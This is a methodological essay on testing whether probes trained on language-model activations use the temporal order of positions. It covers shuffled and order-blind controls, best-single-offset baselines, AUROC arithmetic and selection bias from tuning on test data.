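# Testing whether a probe reads temporal order: shuffled, reversed, single-position and order-blind controls

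## What does it mean for a probe to use the order of a signal?

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a larger model, usually to find out whether those activations carry information about some property. The larger model stays frozen while the probe is trained. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, describe probes as supervised models that predict properties, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's representations. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, cite probes that detect safety violations, strategic deception, mathematical errors and hallucinations in language models.

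Some probes read the activations at one position in a text. Others read a run of successive positions, and these often score higher. This gain can have several causes. A common explanation is that the activations have temporal structure, meaning that something builds up or one thing happens before another, and only a probe that reads the sequence can detect it. But a longer input also brings more data and more parameters, and it may include an especially informative position or a leaked label (a trace of the answer in the input). Any of these can raise the score even if the probe ignores order. Researchers in several fields have developed controls that separate these causes, but applying them first requires a definition of using order.

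### Activations, windows and offsets

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, often several thousand numbers long. These numbers are called activations. A text of 200 tokens gives 200 vectors at each layer, in the same order as the tokens. Positions in the sequence can also be units other than tokens. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), for example, works with activations at the level of sentences.

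Many probing questions concern an event, such as when a model's reasoning goes wrong. The event boundary is the position where the researcher takes the event to begin. An offset is a position's distance from that boundary, so offset -3 is three positions before it. A window is the run of positions that the probe reads, such as offsets -8 to -1.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Several methods extend this to a window. EleutherAI, an open research group, compared three probes for whole texts. A last-token probe reads only the final position. A mean probe averages the vectors and classifies the average. An attention probe computes a weight for each position from the activations there, plus a learned bias that depends on how far into the text the position is, and then scores the weighted sum.

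A mean probe cannot respond to order, because rearranging a window leaves its average unchanged. A probe that sees every position but gives the same score for any ordering serves as an invariant (or order-blind) baseline. Removing the attention probe's position bias makes it invariant too. Any probe that takes a maximum is also invariant. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), for example, measures the instability of a reasoning trace by its largest value, and notes that no permutation of the trace can change that number. A sequence probe is one whose score can change when the positions in its window are reordered. The simplest example is a linear probe with separate weights for each offset.

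### Splits and scores

A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples almost perfectly, including patterns that occur in them only by chance. Researchers therefore fit the weights on a training set and use a separate validation set to make choices such as which offset to read or how strongly to penalise large weights. They leave a third set, the test set, unused until the end and report the probe's score on it. EleutherAI held back 20% of each dataset for testing and chose among four penalty strengths by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the remaining data serves once as the validation set.

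One of two common scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a value of 0 means the probe scores every negative above every positive.

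PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the examples flagged by the probe that are truly positive, and recall is the share of all positives that the probe flags. Researchers usually compute the area as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each positive. In the example above, the positives rank first and third, with precisions of 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is about 0.83.

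Chance-level PR-AUC equals the share of positives. In a simulation in *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on video editing, random scores had an average precision of 0.2 when a fifth of the examples were positive and 0.8 when four fifths were. Chance-level AUROC does not depend on the share of positives. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, found that the AUROC of random predictions stayed centred on 0.5 at class ratios from 99:1 to 1:99. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that correcting a ranking mistake raises PR-AUC more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking, but raises AUROC by the same amount wherever it is.

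### What a window supplies besides order

A window gives a probe more measurements to average. If every position carries the same faint signal plus its own noise, the average is less noisy than any single measurement. This effect can be large. In the harmfulness tests of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, last-token probes averaged an AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 91.3% for average pooling and 92.5% for max pooling, and neither form of pooling uses the order of the tokens.

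A window also gives the probe more parameters. With activations 4,000 numbers long, a linear probe on one position has 4,000 weights, and one with separate weights for eight offsets has 32,000. The window also gives the probe more positions to choose from. If the useful signal is at offset -5, a window probe will beat a probe that reads offset -1 just because the window includes offset -5. The natural comparison is the best-single-offset baseline, a probe that reads only one offset, which the researcher chooses without looking at test data.

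A fair test of whether a probe uses order changes only the arrangement of the measurements and keeps the measurements themselves, the parameters and the available positions the same. The order gain is the resulting drop in score.

### Order as conditional information

Information theory makes this idea exact. Write X for the window, Y for the label, and M for the multiset of X, meaning the collection of vectors in the window with repeats kept and places forgotten. The order information is

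I(Y; X | M),

the information that the arrangement adds about the label for someone who already knows the unordered contents. The usual unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. Since X determines M, the total information splits into two parts:

I(Y; X) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; X | M).

The first part is open to an order-blind probe. The second is not.

Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019) give the theory behind this split in *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks*. They use the empirical measure, a mathematical form of the multiset, which keeps the values in a sequence and discards their order. They prove that, when all orderings of the input are equally likely and rearranging it never changes the probabilities of the label, the label depends on the input only through the empirical measure, plus independent noise, so the order information is zero. At the other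 extreme, *Beyond Mean Frametime* (Thäns and Latoschik, 2026), a study of timing in virtual reality, shows four traces with identical values and histograms that differ only in how the values are arranged into bursts, dwell periods or oscillations.

### A worked example: does A come before B?

Take a window of four positions that holds one A, one B and two blanks. The A can go in any of four places and the B in any of the remaining three, which makes 12 equally likely windows. The label is positive when A precedes B. Writing a dot for a blank, the positives are

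AB··, A·B·, A··B, ·AB·, ·A·B, ··AB,

and the negatives are the same six with A and B exchanged.

*An order-blind probe* must give all 12 windows the same score because they have the same contents. Every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

*A single-offset probe* does surprisingly well, scoring 0.875 when it reads only the first position and gives A the highest score, a blank the middle score and B the lowest. Three of the six positives begin with A and three with a blank. Three of the six negatives begin with B and three with a blank. This gives 36 pairs of a positive and a negative. The positives that begin with A score higher in all 18 of their pairs. The positives that begin with a blank score higher in the 9 pairs where the negative begins with B and tie in the other 9, which count as half each. The total is 31.5 out of 36. The last position does equally well by symmetry,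 but the two middle positions reach only 0.625.

A linear probe with one weight per position solves the task. If A is coded as +1, B as -1 and a blank as 0, and the four positions have weights 3, 1, -1 and -3, the score is the weight at A's position minus the weight at B's position. Because the weights fall from left to right, the score is positive exactly when A comes first, and the AUROC is 1.0. If the same trained probe is given the test windows backwards with their labels unchanged, every score changes sign and the AUROC drops to 0.0.

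The label carries one bit of uncertainty. The contents of the window remove none of it and their arrangement removes all of it, so the order information is exactly 1 bit. The first position alone supplies half a bit, because half the time it holds a letter that determines the label and half the time it holds a blank that gives no information. Even though the window is rich in order information, a probe that reads only the first position scores 0.875. A sequence probe that scored 0.87 on this task would therefore show no advantage over reading that one position.

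### A probe measures only what it can extract

The quantity I(Y; X | M) assumes an ideal reader with unlimited computation, but every real probe has limited computation. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, illustrate the difference with encryption, which preserves all of a sentence's information about its sentiment but makes that information useless to an ordinary classifier. They therefore define usable information relative to a family V of permitted classifiers, as the drop in the best achievable log loss when a classifier from V sees the input.

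The 12 windows can show the same thing if the label is positive when A and B are neighbours. Six windows are then positive and six are negative, and the order information is again 1 bit. But the linear probe now scores exactly 0.5 whatever its weights. Exchanging A and B flips the sign of the probe's output without changing the label, so the outputs in both classes are spread symmetrically around zero. A probe that can multiply the values at adjacent positions scores 1.0. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe would have found no order gain, even though the label depends entirely on order.

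Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, estimate what a representation adds to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline joined to the representation and another on the baseline joined to a block of zeros, then subtract the second probe's performance from the first's. If the baseline is an order-blind summary of the window, the difference estimates usable order information. However, the summary should discard only the order. An average also discards how spread out the values were, so a probe that recovers the spread could be mistaken for one that uses order.

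Order can add little usable information in real data. Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled the words in SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For the language model BERT, the average usable information fell from 1.188 to 1.130 bits on entailment examples and from 1.309 to 1.224 bits on contradictions, so well over 90% of it remained without word order.

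The measured gain from using order can be negative, even though the information that order adds cannot be. EleutherAI notes that a last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe with an extreme position bias, so in principle the attention probe should never do worse. On one group of datasets, however, the results were noisy and the attention probe was not clearly better than the last-token probe.

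Language models raise a further difficulty because an activation vector may encode its own position in the text. If this position information is exact, anyone who has the unordered vectors can recover their order, and I(Y; X | M) is zero even when the label depends entirely on order. An order-blind probe may or may not be able to use this information. In that case, a shuffle measures how much easier it is for a given probe to get the order from the layout of the window than from the vectors themselves.

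### Three things that people call temporal

In the simplest case, a window has two positions, and the positives are (0,1) and the negatives (1,0). Both classes contain the same values, so an order-blind probe scores 0.5. A linear probe on the window scores 1.0 and falls to 0.5 on average when each test window is shuffled, so it passes the shuffle control, the usual test for order. But a probe trained and tested on only the second position also scores 1.0. Passing a shuffle control therefore does not show that a probe needs several positions.

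Nothing has gone wrong with the arithmetic here. The formula above divides information into contents and arrangement. A question about how many positions a probe needs divides the same information by place. In the two-position case the arrangement is worth 1 bit and so is the second position alone, because they are the same bit. It helps to keep apart three findings that papers report under the word "temporal":

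- **Content tied to one offset.** A particular value tends to appear at a particular place, as with the 1 in second position.
- **Direction of change.** The signal rises in one class and falls in the other, whatever its level.
- **A relation between positions.** The label depends on how values stand to one another, as when A and B are neighbours.

Testing a probe on (0,1) against (1,0) cannot show whether it uses the direction of change or the value at a fixed position, because the pairs differ in both. Varying the level separates the two. Suppose the positives are (0,1), (1,2) and so on up to (9,10), and the negatives are the same pairs reversed. The value at the best single position then gives an AUC of only 0.595, while the difference between the two positions still gives 1.0.

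| Label | Order-blind probe | Best single offset | Linear probe, one weight per position | Same linear probe, reversed windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) against (1,0) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Rise against fall, ten levels | 0.5 | 0.595 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| A before B | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| A and B are neighbours | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Published features often mix these meanings. Chrabąszcz and colleagues run a probe at every token of a model's reasoning and treat the resulting curve as a time series. Their features include its mean, variance, slope, autocorrelation and last value. The most useful features for predicting harmful answers described where the curve ends up, while the most useful for predicting mathematical errors described its volatility, such as how often it crosses its own mean. Only the volatility features clearly concern relations between positions. The last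 value depends on the maximum over the whole trace, not just the content at one offset, because the curve is computed from a running maximum over the activations. Shuffling the stored activations would not change that overall maximum.

### Shuffling labels and shuffling order test different things

Two different controls are called shuffling, and they are easy to confuse. Label shuffling permutes the labels across examples and leaves every window intact. Order shuffling permutes the positions inside each window, separately for each example, and leaves every label with its own window.

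*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) used label shuffling, in which the researchers permuted the training labels across examples, refitted the probe with the same settings and scored it on unshuffled test data. This checks whether the probe is so flexible that it could have fitted any target. The null hypothesis is that windows and labels are independent, or I(Y; X) = 0. Order shuffling tests a narrower null hypothesis, that the order adds no information about the label beyond what the contents provide, or I(Y; X | M) = 0. Given enough data, the single-offset probe that scored 0.875 on the A-before-B task would pass a label-shuffling test, and so would a mean probe on any task where averages help. Neither result would be evidence that the probe combines positions in sequence.

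The word "temporal" adds to the confusion. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a probe with up to 99.2% accuracy, against about 50% for probes with shuffled labels, and presents the gap as confirmation of "genuine temporal structure". That structure is a concept about time that the model represents. The shuffled-label control supports this claim but doesn't test whether the order of the activations matters.

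Thäns and Latoschik ran both tests on the same recordings and explain how the tests differ. They asked whether features of a timing trace differ between types of virtual-reality headset. Permuting the headset labels 7,000 times showed that the association was real. They then permuted the measurements within each timing trace. In recordings with matched content, this reduced the separation between headsets, measured by a statistic called Pillai's trace, from 0.671 to 0.375. The remaining separation was still statistically significant, so in these data both the measured values and their order carry information about the headset.

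Much of the probing literature's concern with random labels goes back to a third kind of control, the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such a task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The neural network was much better at memorising tags, though the two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task. Hewitt and Liang stress that they randomise labels by word type, whereas fully random labels are assigned to individual examples and leave no structure to learn. Summaries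 can omit this distinction. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task simply as one that assigns random labels to inputs.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves control tasks optimally. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, so the control score reflects the representation as well as the probe.

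*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations along a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers. Success rates differ by position in the chain, so a probe could reach a high AUROC by inferring a state's position and predicting the success rate there. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes the link between individual states and their outcomes. A probe trained on the real labels that beats this control has found something beyond position, but it may have found it in a single state rather than a sequence of states.

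## Does the window beat the best single position in it?

If a sequence probe does not beat the best single-offset baseline, there is no evidence that it needs several positions, let alone their order. The comparison is easy to run, but how researchers choose the offset can bias the result in either direction.

### Running the comparison

The baseline needs access to every offset in the sequence probe's window. The procedure has five steps:

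1. Divide the examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping everything from one text in the same set.
2. Train a separate probe at every offset, once for each penalty strength under consideration.
3. Score all these probes on the validation set and keep the offset and penalty with the highest score.
4. Refit the probe at that offset on the training and validation sets together.
5. Score it once on the test set.

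The researcher follows the same steps for the sequence probe, choosing settings such as window length instead of the offset, and compares the two probes on the same test examples.

Step 2 calls for separate probes because a probe trained at one position may work poorly at another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction at the last token of each text, then applied it to every token and took the maximum, which lowered the AUROC. The paper attributes the drop to the direction not transferring, since the class averages and the spread of the activations can differ from token to token. Using one fixed probe across the window would therefore underestimate how well most offsets can do.

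With few examples, a single validation set gives noisy choices, and nested cross-validation uses the data better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses nested cross-validation to choose among eight penalty strengths. The researchers divide the data into five folds and set one aside. They choose the penalty by cross-validation within the other four, refit on all four and test on the fold they set aside. They repeat this for each of the other folds.

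A researcher can choose an offset the same way by adding it to the grid, so that 20 offsets and eight penalties give 160 combinations. The chosen offset may then differ between outer folds, in which case the result describes the selection procedure rather than any one offset. The paper pools the scores from all five folds into one AUROC. If the offsets differ, the scores may not share a scale, so it is safer to compute an AUROC for each fold and average the five values.

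The layer should also be chosen without using the evaluation sets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data alone, so that the choice cannot bias the evaluation results.

### Why the last token is a weak opponent

Many papers compare a window with the last token instead of the best single position. The usual reason is that language models process text from left to right, so only the last position can draw on everything before it. But the model may not carry a particular piece of information all the way there. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the belief that it does among the flawed assumptions of probes for truthfulness. For "Boston is in the US.", using a last-token probe means assuming that the full stop holds the whole signal about whether the sentence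 is true.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, measured how much this assumption lowers a probe's performance. They trained probes to detect wrong answers, using validation data to choose a layer for each token position. They compared the last generated token with the "exact answer" token, such as the last token of "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct, probing the exact answer token instead raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gain on trivia was only 0.02, from 0.81 to 0.83. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) has since used exact answer tokens as its main probing position.

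Sometimes the last token is just formatting. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, every prompt ended in the same newline. Moving the probe from that newline to the last token of the choice raised accuracy from about 93% to 99.2%. A window that included the choice could have produced a similar gain over the newline, even if order contributed nothing.

In Chrabąszcz and colleagues' harmfulness tests, the last token did worse than average and max pooling in all 28 combinations of model and training data, and in two its AUROC was below 40%. A hypothetical sequence probe scoring 85% would have beaten the last token's average by 13 points but lost to max pooling, which ignores order, by 7.5. The paper concludes that pooling is necessary, but the comparison with the last token supports a narrower conclusion because it doesn't show whether a better-placed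 single token would have closed the gap.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that using the last response token worked about as well as averaging over the response when the test data resembled the training data. On less familiar data, averaging was more robust, and the last token was only about as robust as a randomly chosen response token.

### How AUROC varies by position

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave 500 trivia questions to seven language models. They trained probes to predict which answers would be wrong and measured them at five successive positions. Position 0 comes after the model has processed the question but before it starts to answer, and position 4 is four tokens later.

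| Model | Position 0 | Position 4 | Best of positions 0–4, at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.583 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.726 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.705 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.671 |

Four tokens made a difference of 0.083 for Pythia-1.4B and almost none for Pythia-6.9B, so a position that suits one model may not suit another. The individual differences are uncertain. Roy and colleagues report p-values below 0.05 for Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, but neither difference survives a Holm correction for testing seven models, although they state that the one for Pythia-1.4B does. The correction requires the smallest of the seven p-values to be below 0.0071, and the p-value for Pythia-1.4B is 0.012.

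The last column exceeds the better of the other two in every row, by 0.043 on average. Some of this difference may come from a better position between 1 and 3, or a better layer. Some may be luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Roy and colleagues describe nested cross-validation for the penalty but no similar step for the position or layer.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) offers a way to check for such luck. The researchers measured how well ten probes predicted whether the model would emit a particular marker, testing each probe at 11 positions from the start of the user's message to 16 tokens into the response. One probe's median AUROC was 0.508 at the end of the user's message and 0.661 at the header that follows it. For comparison, the researchers selected layers in the same way for 12 neutral directions at each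 position. If this selection inflates scores, it inflates those of the neutral directions too.

### What choosing on the test set does

The size of this inflation is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that a window has 20 offsets, each with a true AUROC of 0.60, and that the test set measures each one with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.03. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best test score therefore averages

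0.60 + 1.87 × 0.03 ≈ 0.656,

although no offset is better than 0.60. If the researcher chooses the offset on separate validation data, the test score averages 0.60, as it should.

In practice, errors at different offsets are correlated, because the probes share the same test examples and neighbouring activations often carry similar information. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because the shared part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect which offset scores highest.

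| Candidates, each with true AUROC 0.60 | Average best test score, independent errors | Average best test score, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.617 | 0.608 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.616 |
| 20 | 0.656 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 0.675 | 0.634 |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, picking the best of 20 offsets on the test set adds 0.025, which is as large as some gains that papers attribute to temporal structure.

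Choosing a probe's settings on the test set inflates its score, so the bias can favor either the baseline or the sequence probe. Suppose the sequence probe has a true AUROC of 0.64 and every single offset has 0.60. If the researcher picks the baseline's offset on the test set and the errors are independent, the baseline averages 0.656 and the sequence probe appears to be worse. Now suppose the sequence probe has no advantage, but the researcher tries five window lengths at each of four layers and reports the best test score. With a correlation of 0.8 among these 20 versions, the sequence probe averages 0.625 against an unbiased baseline of 0.60, a spurious gain of 0.025. Making both choices on the test set does not reliably cancel the errors, since overlapping windows and separate offsets are unlikely to have the same correlations.

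Researchers seldom know the correlation. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tests probes at nine points in the same 200 generated texts. One of its significance tests is a permutation test that flips the labels identically at all nine points, which preserves the correlations between the points, so they don't need to be estimated.

The same paper replaces each AUROC with the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, to allow for probes whose direction is ambiguous. This rule also uses the evaluation data to choose, in this case between a probe and its reverse. With the paper's 124 examples of one class and 76 of the other, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard error of about 0.04, and the rule would raise its average from 0.50 to about 0.53. The training labels already determine a supervised probe's direction, so the baseline does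 not need this adjustment.

### How large the effect is in practice

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured the effect of choosing a layer by its test score. They used six networks that process EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), five of them public and one their own. They applied a pretrained and a randomly initialised version of each to three datasets, giving 36 combinations. For each combination, they trained a linear probe at every internal stage of the network, then compared the highest test score at any stage with the test score at the stage that did best on validation data.

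Choosing the stage on validation data instead of the test set lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate stage appeared to beat the network's final output when chosen on the test set but fell more than 0.01 below it when chosen on validation data.

The mean drop varied widely between datasets. It was 0.075 on the Alzheimer's dataset, which has 159 test windows from four people, and 0.016 and 0.011 on the two datasets of imagined movement, which have 1,152 and 2,600 test windows. (The first of these two uses accuracy, so the overall average mixes two measures.) The Alzheimer's data account for about three quarters of the total. Scores on small test sets have larger errors, so chance can inflate the highest score more.

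The drop can never be negative, because no stage can score above the highest test score. It may occur because the highest test score is inflated by luck, or because the stage chosen on the validation data really is worse. The second explanation is plausible for the Alzheimer's data, where a stage that suits the people in the validation set may not suit the four people in the test set. The 0.034 is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the inflation.

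### Validation data can pick the wrong offset

Choosing the offset on validation data removes the upward bias, but it can leave the baseline too weak. Suppose one offset has a true AUROC of 0.64 and the other 19 have 0.60, again with independent errors of 0.03 on the validation set. The good offset is then chosen only about a third of the time, and the baseline's test score averages 0.613. A sequence probe that reads only the good offset would score 0.64 and appear to gain 0.027 from its window. With four times as much validation data, the errors halve, the good offset is chosen about 77% of the time, and the baseline averages 0.631.

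Near-ties between layers are common. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), AUROC forms a broad plateau across the upper-middle layers. The smaller of two models peaks at 0.726 at layer 23, but the confidence interval there overlaps those of most neighbouring layers. A near-tie does little harm if the candidates are equally good on the test data, but they may not be. For one model on the Alzheimer's data, Jeon and colleagues found that pretraining improved the probe's score by 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because the runs selected different stages whose validation scores were nearly tied.

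The validation data may also differ from the data that matter. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that its general validation procedure selected unusually early layers for two existing probes, and that these layers separated lies from honest answers weakly or barely above chance in most evaluations. It used later layers for its main results and reported the early ones as controls. Publishing the score at every offset similarly lets readers see whether the selected offset stands out or a neighbour would have done better.

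### Giving both probes the same tuning budget

A comparison between two probes is unfair if one gets more tuning, even when all the tuning is done on validation data. A researcher may try dozens of settings for a new sequence probe but run the baseline once with default values. Each test score would still be an unbiased estimate of that probe's performance, but the difference between the scores would include the benefit of the extra tuning.

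This benefit can be as large as the disputed gain. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned whole EEG networks, choosing each model's learning rate on validation data instead of using a shared one raised the test score by an average of 0.031 (range −0.019 to +0.148). Linear probes have fewer settings and may gain less, but a sequence probe with several layers is more like those networks.

Random seeds can have a similar effect. Jeon and colleagues found that probe scores from two random initialisations of the same EEG network differed by 0.030 on average. If those scores are roughly normal, the best of five initialisations would average about 0.03 above the mean. Researchers should therefore average each probe's score over the same number of seeds rather than report its best run.

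The models being compared also need similar capacity. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared a recurrent network, which reads tokens in sequence, with a network that reads each token separately. The researchers gave the single-token network about 112,000 parameters to match the recurrent one, so that any remaining advantage would be harder to attribute to size.

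A sequence model may also have a shortcut that the baseline lacks, such as the window's position in the text. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) found that a sequence model had an advantage of 4 to 5.5 percentage points at most layers on one measure. With a positional shortcut removed, the advantage was 2.3 points at layer 2, 1.9 at layer 20 and 0.4 at layer 32. If the position can be inferred from a probe's input, the single-offset baseline should receive it as an extra input.

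### When the best position differs between examples

A single fixed offset can be an unfair comparison when the informative position varies between windows. Suppose that every positive window of eight positions contains a 1 at a random position and 0 everywhere else, and every negative window contains only zeros. A probe at any one offset reads a 1 in an eighth of the positive windows and a 0 in the rest, which tie with the negative windows, so its AUROC is 1/8 + 7/8 × 0.5, or about 0.56. A probe that takes the maximum over the window has an AUROC of 1.0. The window adds 0.44 even though the order of its values carries no information about the label.

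Exact answer tokens, for example, appear at a different place in each response. A fair baseline for them is max pooling, or a selector that can pick a different position for each example but has no access to the order of the positions. The method that Orgad and colleagues used to find the answer does have access to order, because it uses a language model that processes the response in sequence. EleutherAI's attention probe comes closer to a fair baseline if its position bias is removed, although it blends positions instead of picking one.

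Researchers studying video faced the same problem earlier. To test whether a task needed video, they compared a video model with an image model that saw one frame, usually the middle one or one picked at random. Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, pointed out that many frames are blurred or uninformative, so the image model could do poorly just because it was given a bad frame. They built a stronger baseline called the atemporal probe.

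The atemporal probe starts with a random sample of frames in shuffled order. A frozen image model, CLIP, turns each frame into a vector separately. A small selector network compares the vectors with one another and with the question, but has no information about their positions in the video. It passes one vector on unchanged, and the answer must come from that vector alone. Buch and colleagues train the selector on the final task, so it learns which kinds of frame are useful.

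On How2QA, a set of questions about instructional videos, a single frame gave 50.1% accuracy and averaging the frames gave 55.7%. The best earlier video model in the comparison reached 60.9%, above both of these but below the atemporal probe's 65.1%. On NExT-QA, a benchmark meant to test understanding of time and causation, a video model called HGA beat the single frame by 6.0 points but the atemporal probe by only 0.5. On the questions specifically about time, HGA beat the single frame by 11.7 points and the atemporal probe by 4.0.

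The selector has to work without the test labels. Buch and colleagues also ran an oracle that picked whichever frame gave the correct answer, and they called it an upper bound. An oracle like this is a poor baseline for probes because it can score well on pure noise. Suppose each example has two offsets with independent, purely random scores, and the oracle takes the higher score for positives and the lower for negatives. A positive then scores below a negative only if both of its scores are below both of the negative's, which happens one time in six. The AUROC is therefore 0.83 without any signal, and with four offsets it is 0.99.

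Buch and colleagues then used the atemporal probe to find questions that a model could not answer from one frame. On this harder part of NExT-QA, the atemporal probe scored 20.2% and HGA scored 44.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. The probe's score is low partly because the researchers selected the questions using the confidence and agreement of several atemporal probes. HGA's score is more informative, but it doesn't isolate order. HGA uses motion features that CLIP's single-frame vectors lack, and it can combine evidence from several frames, which doesn't require knowing their order.

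## How much can a probe gain from a window while ignoring its order?

A probe can score much higher by combining evidence from several positions, even when their order carries no information. To measure the gain from order, a researcher therefore needs a baseline that combines the positions as well as possible without using their order.

### The gain from averaging

Suppose that each position in a window supplies one number, such as the output of a linear probe there. Within each class the numbers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean for positives is higher than the mean for negatives by d. The AUROC at any single position is

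AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The √2 comes from comparing a random positive with a random negative, since the difference between them has a variance of 2. With d = 0.5, the AUROC is 0.638.

Averaging K positions leaves the gap between the classes at d but shrinks the noise. If the noise at any two positions has correlation r, the average has a variance of (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. Measured in standard deviations of the average, the gap between the classes becomes

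d × √(K / (1 + (K − 1)r)).

With five positions and independent noise, the gap grows from 0.5 to 1.118 and the AUROC rises to 0.785. If the noise is correlated between positions at r = 0.5, the gap is only 0.645 and the AUROC is 0.676.

| Positions averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| 2 | 0.691 | 0.676 | 0.658 | 0.642 |
| 5 | 0.785 | 0.722 | 0.676 | 0.644 |
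| 20 | 0.943 | 0.765 | 0.687 | 0.645 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.785 | 0.691 | 0.645 |

This table contains no order information. All positions have the same distribution and all pairs have the same correlation, so rearranging a window never changes how likely it is under either class. The window average is the best possible score here, even for a sequence probe. Even so, with five positions and independent noise, averaging the window beats the best single offset by 0.147.

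Researchers can estimate d and r from the training data and calculate roughly how much averaging should add. Neighbouring activations are often similar, so r may be high and the gain small. If a window adds much more than the formula predicts, the probe is using something other than averaging, though not necessarily order.

Averaging can also hurt performance. If only one of five positions carries the signal and the noise is independent, the gap between the class means, in standard deviations, falls from d to d/√5. With d = 1.5, the AUROC drops from 0.856 at the signal position to 0.682 for the average. A linear sequence probe could beat the mean by 0.17 by reading only the signal position, so a researcher needs a best-single-offset baseline as well as an order-invariant one. EleutherAI found that mean probes generally beat last-token probes on one collection of text-classification datasets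 and generally lost to them on another.

The choice of positions to average matters for the same reason. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinations by averaging activations over the response only. It leaves out the source passage and the question because faithful and unfaithful responses to the same passage share those tokens.

### Which features ignore order

The table sorts common features of a window by whether shuffling can change them.

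| Order-blind | Not order-blind |
|---|---|
| Mean, median | Slope over time |
| Maximum, minimum | Position of the peak |
| Variance | Successive differences |
| Share of values above a threshold | Longest run above a threshold |
| Sorted values, histogram | Autocorrelation, first value, last value |

It is easy to misjudge how some features depend on order. The average of the successive differences is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, because the intermediate values cancel. The average absolute difference depends on the whole arrangement but is the same when the sequence is reversed. Some ways of pooling video frames also give the same result in both directions.

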